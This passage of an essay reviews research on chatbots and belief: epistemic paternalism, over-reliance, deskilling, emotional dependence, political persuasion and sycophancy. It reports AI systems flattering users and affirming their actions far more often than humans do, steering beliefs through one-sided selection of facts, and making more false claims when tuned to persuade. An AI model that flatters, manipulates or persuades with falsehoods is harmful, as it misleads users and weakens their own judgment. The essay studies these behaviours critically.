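It is easier to apply to a scan reader than to a chatbot. Developers can test a scan reader on the one task it performs, but people ask a chatbot about anything. Lange also leaves open whether current language models count as authorities. Laypeople will also find the last exception hard to use. The headache patient may know that the pain came on within seconds without realising that this matters. Hardwig raised the same difficulty about human experts, noting that a patient who suspects a doctor is incompetent would usually need a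 doctor's knowledge to confirm it.

### When a borrowed belief becomes the user's own

Guingrich and colleagues are more interested in how a claim affects someone after they accept it than in whether they should accept it. Their three conditions for belief offloading are uptake, formation and integration.

In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot to help word a message to a romantic partner about something the partner did. Getting help with the wording is ordinary cognitive offloading, like saving a phone number instead of memorising it. But the chatbot also expresses sympathy and suggests that the partner was inconsiderate. Uptake occurs if the user starts to believe, at least partly because of this framing, that the partner doesn't respect them. Formation occurs if the user reasons from the belief or acts on it, perhaps by starting an argument. Integration occurs if the belief lasts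 and keeps guiding decisions about the relationship. It may then lead to other beliefs, such as that the partner never cared. The user might feel throughout that these conclusions were entirely their own.

Guingrich and colleagues first present all three conditions as necessary but later say uptake and formation may be enough. A sympathetic friend could have much the same effect as the chatbot. The conditions also don't require the belief to be false or poorly supported, so someone who learns from a chatbot that smoke alarms need testing, tests theirs, and makes a habit of it seems to meet all three, and is better off.

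The distinction between delegation and offloading is more helpful for finding the harm. A person who delegates asks the system to collect the arguments and then decides what to believe, while a person who offloads believes something mainly because the system endorsed it, or keeps believing it because the system keeps affirming it.

### Bad outcomes and lost judgment

If the chatbot was wrong about the partner and the argument ended a good relationship, the harm is in the consequences. To see whether there could be another kind of harm, suppose the chatbot was right about the partner and stays right about every similar question. The user makes good decisions but can no longer tell, without asking the chatbot, whether somebody is treating them badly.

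Guingrich and colleagues would say that this person has lost some epistemic agency, the capacity to form, revise and endorse beliefs for reasons one recognises as one's own. They may be unable to explain what they believe and why, and their values may drift towards ones they never chose or examined. A defender of dependence could reply, with Hardwig, that people are in this position about most of what they believe. Few of us could explain why relativity is correct, and we don't seem any worse off for it.

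The comparison with relativity offers limited reassurance, because Hardwig's argument covers only matters on which there is expert opinion based on long and systematic inquiry. Nobody has made such an inquiry into this particular relationship, and some of the best evidence about it is the user's own experience, of which a chatbot has only what the user types.

Hardwig also says that people choose where to be independent. To choose well, they need enough judgment to decide which experts to trust and to notice when an expert has a motive to mislead them. Guingrich and colleagues describe a person who takes an AI system's word on which news sources are reliable and then believes whatever those sources report. Someone who lets the system decide which sources to trust may have no way to notice that their trust has become misplaced. Even someone who cares only about consequences should worry about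 this unless they are sure the system will stay reliable. The risk is greater if many people depend on the same system. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users talk to one of a few chatbots, so an update to one of them could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

Some people think that being able to judge for oneself is part of a good life, and that losing this ability is a harm even if nothing ever goes wrong as a result. Others think the ability is valuable only for what it helps people get. Experiments cannot settle this disagreement, but AI safety researchers can treat lost judgment as a risk on either view, because every AI system sometimes fails.

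### What counts as epistemic paternalism

Even if some dependence is harmful, it may be wrong for others to prevent it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman opened the modern debate about epistemic paternalism in 1991 with the example of a judge who keeps evidence such as hearsay or the defendant's past crimes from a jury because jurors may give it too much weight. According to Joshi, in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, the judge breaks the plausible rule that whoever controls the evidence on a question should share all the relevant evidence that is easy to share. Goldman argued that breaking this rule can be right if it helps the jury reach the truth.

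In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson argues that Goldman's definition is too narrow, because withholding evidence is only one way to interfere with what people believe. A doctor might tell patients about a condition they had asked not to hear about. A teacher might stress a strength of one theory and leave out those of its rival, or present the evidence in an order that favours one conclusion. Later philosophers therefore broadened the definition to cover any interference with how people inquire that aims to improve their beliefs or understanding and is done without consulting them. Jackson thinks the test should be consent rather than consultation, since someone who asks your opinion and then ignores it is still being paternalistic. The interference must also be intentional and significant, or anyone who wrote an informative book would be a paternalist.

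Whether an intervention is paternalistic also depends on its motive. If a company stops its chatbot from encouraging a user's delusion because the user might attack someone, or because it wants to avoid a lawsuit, it is protecting other people or itself, which isn't paternalism. Jackson doubts that many real interventions are meant only to improve people's beliefs. Even Goldman's judge presumably cares about the jurors' beliefs mainly because the innocent should go free.

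### What outsiders don't know

Paternalism can fail to improve anyone's beliefs if the people who interfere don't know enough about those they want to help. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, imagines an expert in a library who overhears someone looking for books about the Vietnam War and hides the least reliable one to help her. The reader's interests may change, perhaps to war photography or the battles in which her father fought, and the hidden book might be a good introduction to one of those subjects. She may also need time to think about what she has learned more than she needs another fact. An outsider rarely knows such things without asking, and asking would turn the interference into ordinary help.

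Simpson accepts epistemic paternalism in narrow settings such as trials, where everyone knows in advance which question the jury has to answer. Simpson objects to extending it to public life in general, and also worries that people with worse motives would try to take over any system for controlling information.

Joshi adds that the importance of a fact can depend on what else a person knows. Suppose a developer finds that people with ordinary headaches panic when a chatbot mentions brain haemorrhages, and so trains it not to mention them. Most users end up with more accurate beliefs about their headaches. But a user whose headache came on within seconds never learns that a haemorrhage could be the cause. Joshi calls such side effects epistemic spillovers. To avoid them, a paternalist must be an expert on the subject and know roughly what evidence the other person already has. Joshi thinks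 spillovers will usually be harmful, because people are generally good at seeing what new evidence supports.

A chatbot is better placed than a judge or a public health poster to overcome these objections because it can ask the user whether the headache was sudden, or ask a student whether they want the answer or only a hint. Developers therefore have less excuse for deciding such things for users without consulting them.

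### Grading the measures

Jackson notes that interference comes in degrees, from telling people a fact they didn't ask for to lying and threats. The measures that developers have proposed or could adopt against false belief and dependence also vary in how much they interfere. The table does not cover whether they work, which is a matter for experiments.

| Measure | Example | Effect on the user's inquiry | Is it epistemic paternalism? |
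|---|---|---|---|
| Honest uncertainty | Saying that a headache has several possible causes | Adds information | No |
| Not flattering | Pointing out the flaw in a business plan | Adds information | No |
| Showing sources | Linking to the guideline behind some advice | Makes checking easier | No |
| Added friction | Asking for a rough attempt before drafting a message | Slows it down | Yes, if the user hasn't agreed to it and can't turn it off |
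| Urging breaks | Suggesting a pause after three hours | Interrupts it briefly | Hardly, if the user can carry on |
| Withholding answers | Refusing to solve a problem so that the user will think | Closes off one source | Yes, unless the user asked for this |
| Steering beliefs | Leaving out true facts that might lead to the "wrong" conclusion | Influences where it ends | Yes, and the user may not notice |

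The charge of paternalism starts to hold when a system adds friction that users haven't agreed to and can't turn off. The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, whom Joshi quotes, says that interfering with someone's inquiry means constraining their ability to "access, collect, and evaluate information" as they see fit. Compulsory friction does this, if only slightly, while honest uncertainty, candour and sources do not. The charge fails when users choose the friction, as they might choose a strict tutor, because they have consented to it.

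Urging breaks comes later in the list than compulsory friction but is less intrusive, because the user can ignore the suggestion. It is usually meant to protect the user's health or mood, so if it is paternalism at all, it is mostly the ordinary kind. Honesty can also become paternalistic in one situation, when a chatbot gives a patient a prognosis they have said they don't want to hear.

Being open about withholding an answer makes a large difference, because a user who gets a plain refusal can look elsewhere, while one who gets an incomplete answer that seems complete has no reason to. Steering is worse for the same reason. A developer who had a chatbot select only the true facts that favour an approved conclusion would be doing what the truthful sycophant described earlier does, but in support of the developer's opinion instead of the user's.

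A measure can be paternalistic and still be justified, as Goldman thought it was when a judge keeps evidence from a jury. But court rules are public, jurors know that they may not be hearing everything, and the jury has a single question to answer. A company that filters a chatbot's answers in secret has none of these safeguards. Governments should be even more careful, because users can stop using a company's product more easily than they can escape a law. A law that makes companies publish their chatbots' error rates restricts the companies and gives users more information, whereas a law that forbids chatbots to mention some piece of evidence restricts what users can find out.

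### Influence that nobody can avoid

Developers may reply that they shape people's beliefs whatever they do. A chatbot has to put some facts before others, leave most out, and adopt some tone. If training on human ratings has taught it to flatter, developers who leave it alone leave users exposed to flattery. On this argument, developers can only choose whether to influence people carelessly or well, so the charge of paternalism fails.

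The premise is right, and it answers objections to developers removing flattery. Joshi agrees that speakers always have to select and simplify, and doesn't count this as interference. But it doesn't follow that developers may choose which beliefs their users should end up with. In Joshi's example of paternalistic selection, research on some subject supports two broad claims, but researchers tell the public about only one, because people who heard both might not accept a third claim that the researchers know to be true. These researchers are doing what Goldman's judge does. To avoid paternalism, they would have to give a representative summary and let people draw their own conclusions.

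A developer could apply a similar test to a chatbot by asking whether the company would keep a rule even if it led users to conclusions the company disliked. A rule that the chatbot should express as much confidence as the evidence warrants could pass this test, but a rule that it should make users more favourable to nuclear power could not, even if a more favourable view is justified.

The test doesn't require a chatbot to be neutral between truth and falsehood. When someone asks whether vaccines are safe, a representative summary will say that the evidence strongly supports their safety and mention the known side effects. Writing that summary requires judging which studies are sound, and the people who make those judgments can be wrong or biased. Joshi admits that there are grey areas, such as a report that mentions an inconvenient finding only in footnote 38. Another would be a chatbot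 that mentions a side effect only when the user asks about it by name.

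## Experiments on over-reliance, dependence and loss of skill

The case for adding friction to a chatbot, or having it suggest breaks, depends partly on how much harm this would prevent. Researchers look for that harm in controlled experiments, where they change one thing about how people use an AI system and measure the effect. In some, they deliberately give people wrong advice. In others, they let people use an assistant for a while, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it.

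### How researchers measure reliance

Most experiments on whether people accept wrong answers from AI use a design that Ibrahim and colleagues trace to older research on human advice. A "judge" has to answer a question, and an "advisor", here an AI system, suggests an answer. The simplest measure of reliance is how often the judge's final answer matches the advisor's.

This measure can mislead because people who match the advisor may simply have agreed with it already. Suppose two people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, see the AI's answers, and may then change their own. Both end up agreeing with the AI 82 times. The first person agreed on 70 questions from the start and switched on 12 of the other 30, while the second agreed on 40 and switched on 42 of the other 60. The switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's answer, is 40% for the first person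 and 70% for the second. For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. If someone guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, hears 300 from the AI and settles on 250, the weight of advice is 0.5.

Neither measure shows whether people were right to change their answers. The first person gained by switching if the AI was right on ten of those 12 questions, and lost if it was right on only two. The over-reliance rate does show this, but it can only be measured when the AI's advice is wrong, so researchers often plant errors to get enough such cases.

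This plan doesn't suit conversations with chatbots well. People often ask before they have an answer of their own, so there is nothing to compare their final answer with. A reply can also be partly right, and it can shape how someone thinks about a question even if they reject its conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of a chatbot's text people keep, whether they open its sources, and whether they achieve what they wanted. They would define over-reliance as relying on the chatbot and not getting the desired outcome. This definition would help with questions that have no standard answer, but it makes over-reliance depend on luck. Someone who sensibly followed good advice and was unlucky would count as over-reliant, but the headache patient would not, despite accepting good advice without checking it.

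### Following wrong advice

Medical images suit the older measures well, because each image has a known correct reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers had made up but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

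| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. However, the gaps overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the first column and the comparison does not include the same radiologists working alone.

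A smaller experiment did include that comparison, with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examining 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. The readers may have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find. An experiment that counted only accepted suggestions would not have detected this effect, because the readers had not accepted a false statement.

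Both experiments contained far more AI errors than a hospital would normally see, so they show that experts can be misled but not how often this happens in practice. AI can also bring a large benefit overall even if doctors over-rely on it in some cases. In a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The rate of cancers found between screenings was no worse with AI.

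Doctors sometimes rely on AI too little. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. A warning that made these doctors more suspicious of everything GPT-4 wrote could have lowered their scores.

People also over-rely on advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert. However, one AI system can give the same wrong advice in many hospitals at once.

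### Learning with an assistant

Correct answers can also harm a person if using them takes the place of learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this with 52 programmers. They had to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

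The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap equal to 0.74 times the typical spread of scores (Cohen's *d* = 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. The AI group was not significantly faster, and some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

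The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, so Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by getting stuck and working out why. This matters if programmers are expected to supervise AI-written code, since much of that job is finding faults.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues ran three larger experiments with people recruited online. Participants worked through a series of problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem and faced no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

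| Task | People analysed | Solved: AI removed / never had AI | Skipped: AI removed / never had AI | *d* for problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment they screened everyone beforehand on three easy problems, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. Six points on a three-problem test is about one extra unsolved problem for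 every five or six people.

In both studies, how well people did afterwards seemed to depend on how they had used the assistant. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the 12 programmers who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged 24% to 39% on the quiz, depending on their pattern of use. Another 12, who asked it about concepts or to explain the code, averaged 65% to 86%. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI.

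People chose how to use the assistant, and those who ask for explanations may be more able or more interested, so we can't conclude that asking for explanations protects learning. Liu and colleagues' figures suggest that this kind of selection was at work. Some people in the AI group said they never used the assistant, and they later solved 89% of the fraction problems, compared with 77% in the group without one. The assistant is unlikely to have caused this difference, since they didn't use it.

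The results also do not show that people lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin studied people learning something new. In the fractions experiments, the group without AI had just solved about a dozen problems unaided, so much of its advantage may have come from practice that the AI group missed. Missed practice matters to a learner, but an hour of it is easy to make up. Both teams tested people right after the task, and Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours or whether it would build up over months of use.

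Participants in experiments done at home can also ignore instructions. In early versions of Shen and Tamkin's study, 25% to 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues relied on asking people not to use outside help.

The age of the models is a weaker objection to these experiments than to studies of wrong answers. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, which is out of date but could already write full solutions to both tasks. Liu and colleagues put the solution to each problem in the assistant's instructions, so a better model would not have helped people more than GPT-5 did. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding tools, which do more of the work themselves, to leave people knowing even less.

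A deeper objection is that some of these skills, like mental arithmetic, may not be worth keeping. A programmer whose tools write, test and repair all the code may never need to know Trio. Liu and colleagues reply that children who never master fractions cannot go on to algebra. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a calculator almost never makes a mistake, whereas a chatbot can take over writing, judgment and critical reasoning and make errors in all of them. This is a good argument for protecting general judgment, but neither a quiz on Trio nor a set of three fraction problems measures it.

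### Detection rates in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is a better test of the objection because the skill clearly matters. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

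The study by Budzyń and colleagues was observational, comparing two periods without randomly assigning doctors or patients. The patients may have differed between the periods in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for, or the season may have affected the results. The drop is a reason to worry about deskilling, but the study does not establish that AI caused it.

A Norwegian study found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

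| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. These doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

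Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients during the months when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may become less watchful while they are used to having AI and recover once it is gone. If so, the risk is greatest where AI is available only on some days.

Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, Repici and colleagues found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a hospital gained those 14.4 points when it used AI and lost 6 points, as in Poland, when it didn't, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in more than about 29% of procedures. This calculation combines results from different hospitals, and it fails where AI brings no gain, as among the experienced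 Norwegian doctors, because nothing would offset a loss of skill.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Emotional dependence takes longer to develop than a wrong answer, so it needs a longer trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. A questionnaire measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, based on how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they would be without it. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the researchers registered this outcome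 in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

The differences between the groups were small and perhaps surprising. After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, Fang and colleagues estimated that dependence was 0.07 lower with the neutral voice than with text and 0.11 lower with the expressive voice. It was 0.06 lower for people who had personal conversations than for those who could talk about anything.

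The adjustment makes the results for voice hard to interpret. People used the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, and longer use was associated with higher dependence. An expressive voice could therefore lower dependence for each minute of use but keep people talking for longer. A company deciding whether to offer one would want to know the combined effect, which the adjusted figure does not give.

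People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial more dependent on it, lonelier, and less sociable with other people. Fang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to heavy or light use, so they cannot tell whether heavy use caused any of this. People who are becoming lonely may turn to the chatbot more often. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether having one made people more or less lonely.

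Most participants also had little chance to become dependent, since they used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average. Their mean dependence score after the first week was 1.45, near the bottom of the scale. The researchers used that score as the baseline, so any dependence that formed in the first week did not count as a change. The model was GPT-4o, and its age matters more here than in the studies of learning because a newer chatbot may have a different manner and people may respond to it differently.

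### Tests of remedies

Training users may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly gave some of them a language model's ordinary suggestions and gave the others suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately, even though they could choose whether to consult the model. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it could not test whether the course reduced over-reliance.

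Explanations are another popular remedy, because they seem to let users check the system's reasoning. But most methods only approximate what the system did, after it has answered, and different methods can give contradictory explanations for the same answer. Sánchez concludes that a persuasive explanation may raise users' trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, although the evidence for this is limited. If Sánchez is right, such an explanation would increase both justified and unjustified reliance.

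A chatbot can also tell users when it is unsure. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which such signals changed how much people relied on AI, but the few that used language models mostly asked people to judge whether factual statements were true. Whether the signals help depends on how well they pick out wrong answers, since users may also reject correct answers that are marked as uncertain.

| Answers marked uncertain | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Correct choices |
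|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80 |
| 12 wrong and 8 right | 14 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 82 |
| 4 wrong and 16 right (no better than chance) | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 74 |

Both sets of warnings reduce over-reliance, but the randomly placed ones leave the user worse off than no warnings. An experimenter who reported only how often people accepted wrong answers would count both as successes. Good warnings are hard to produce because it is still difficult to calculate how likely a language model's answer is to be right, and training on human ratings tends to reward a confident tone.

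Designers can also make users think before they accept an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend friction such as an extra click at an important decision. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger friction in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web game. Some students had a coding agent, an AI tool that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

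The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they understood their own code much less well (*d* above 0.8). When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, the agent users did not do much better than the other students, even though they had started with better code. Balepur and colleagues report that the agent users did worse at this stage once the analysis adjusts for the quality of the first version. This result is less secure than the others because the agent had itself affected that quality, so adjusting for it loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

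Making students write the code preserved their understanding but made them slower and less accurate. They still preferred agents, citing speed and ease of use, although they recognised that they understood less when using them. A company that added this much friction to its product might lose customers to one that did not. The experiment did not measure how often students accepted wrong answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about whether writing the code reduces over-reliance.

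Making a chatbot behave like a teacher may not be enough either. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compares three kinds of help for people learning to program. Learners who used a chatbot instructed to teach averaged 49.8 on a later test, and those who used an ordinary chatbot averaged 61.5. Learners who had guidance and a workspace where they built, ran and repaired their own programs averaged 68.0. Scores within each group varied by about 30 points, so the order could be due to chance, but the results don't support the assumption that a chatbot that teaches will always leave people more capable than one that answers.

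### Cause and classification

Random assignment lets researchers say what caused a difference. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned programmers to work with or without an assistant, so the assistant is the most likely reason for the lower scores of those who had one. The same reasoning does not apply to the Polish doctors, to the heaviest users in the four-week trial, or to programmers who chose to ask for explanations. Even in a randomised trial, researchers can identify only the effects of what they vary. They have varied an hour's access to an assistant and the voice of a chatbot, but they have not tested the effects of turning to AI first for ten years.

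Better trials could fill these gaps without settling whether the problem belongs to AI safety. Balepur and colleagues treat poor understanding as a problem for the designers of coding agents, and suggest that agents should write simpler code and discourage lazy prompts. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, describe deskilling as a risk that AI safety has overlooked. Both groups could accept every result reported here and still disagree about whether AI safety should cover the problem, because the trials measure how much people understand, not how much their lack of understanding matters. A student who cannot explain the code for a game has lost very little, but a programmer who understood the software in an insulin pump equally badly could miss a fault that kills someone. The two might get the same score on a comprehension test.

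A problem can still be a safety problem even if a design change would solve it. The blade guard on a circular saw, for example, is both a design feature and a safety measure. An experiment can show how many injuries the guard prevents, but not which department should be responsible for it.

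## Experiments on how chatbots change beliefs

To study how chatbots change beliefs on matters such as a tax proposal or a quarrel with a sister, researchers compare people's opinions before and after a conversation, or compare the opinions of people who talked to chatbots given different instructions. They can't count how often people accept a chatbot's errors, as they do in studies of mammograms, because there is no established correct answer to check the replies against. These comparisons show how much a chatbot changed people's opinions, but not whether the change was good for them.

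### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position. Those who had initially disagreed with that position moved 15.2 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

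In these experiments, using personal information to tailor arguments to each person added less than half a point on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade this way. The number of factual claims mattered more. Chatbots told to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could. When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per nine-minute conversation, which left users about 20 seconds to check each one.

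Training also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For a small model that anyone can download, this raised the effect on opinions from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as one version of GPT-4o.

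The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Overall, an automated fact-checker, which Hackenburg and colleagues tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not. Under the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. This works out to about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9.

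The false claims may not have been what changed people's minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also did not make conversations more persuasive across all conditions, once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A developer who trained a chatbot only to persuade might therefore get more falsehoods without wanting or benefiting from them.

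*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later set of experiments that compared AI with recruited human persuaders. The researchers offered the best human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
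|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Two more 4-hour sessions, studying the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children, though the canvassers could only use text.

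Outside an experiment, few people may want to spend nine minutes debating policy with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 as a major limit on AI persuasion. This limits persuasion less when people choose to ask a chatbot about politics, as many now do.

### Flattery and quarrels

The persuasive chatbots in these experiments argued for a position someone else had chosen, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports the position the user already holds. Training on human ratings can encourage sycophancy.

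*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. It compared the models' replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice with those of Reddit users and advice columnists. The people affirmed the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models did so in about 87% on average, a difference of 48 percentage points. The phrase "49% more often" in the paper's summary is easy to misread as a relative increase, which would be a much smaller difference. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that individual models were between 38 and 55 percentage points above the human rate. These figures count only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the action. The typical model gave just 885 such replies, so most of its replies are not counted.

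Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum's users had judged against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was 0% by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Any adviser who sometimes disagreed with the forum's users would have looked more flattering than they did, but 51% is a high rate of disagreement.

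Three experiments then tested how affirmation affects people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of a supportive chatbot compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
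|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. This is a problem for any plan to protect users only by reminding them that they are talking to a machine.

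People also preferred the supportive chatbot. In the live experiment, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. An intention to return after one conversation is far from a lasting habit, though the paper's title refers to it as dependence.

Political opinions respond similarly. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes an experiment in which Rathje and colleagues had people discuss subjects such as gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or one with no special instructions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging one did the opposite. Participants considered the validating chatbot unbiased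 and the challenging one highly biased. A one-sided selection of facts accounted for the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. The truthful sycophant that Chandra and colleagues modelled also misled its users by choosing which facts to mention. A developer who removed the validation but not the one-sided selection of facts would therefore leave the cause of the attitude change in place.

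### Changing minds for the better

Chatbots can also change beliefs for the better. Researchers had come to think that evidence could do little against conspiracy theories because such beliefs meet psychological needs, as Walsh reports in *MIT study*. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had believers discuss their theory with a chatbot that responded to the evidence each of them found convincing. *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories* reports that three rounds of dialogue weakened the belief by 20% on average, and that the effect was still there two months later.

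Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 paper cites one experiment in which AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs and another in which it talked people into them.

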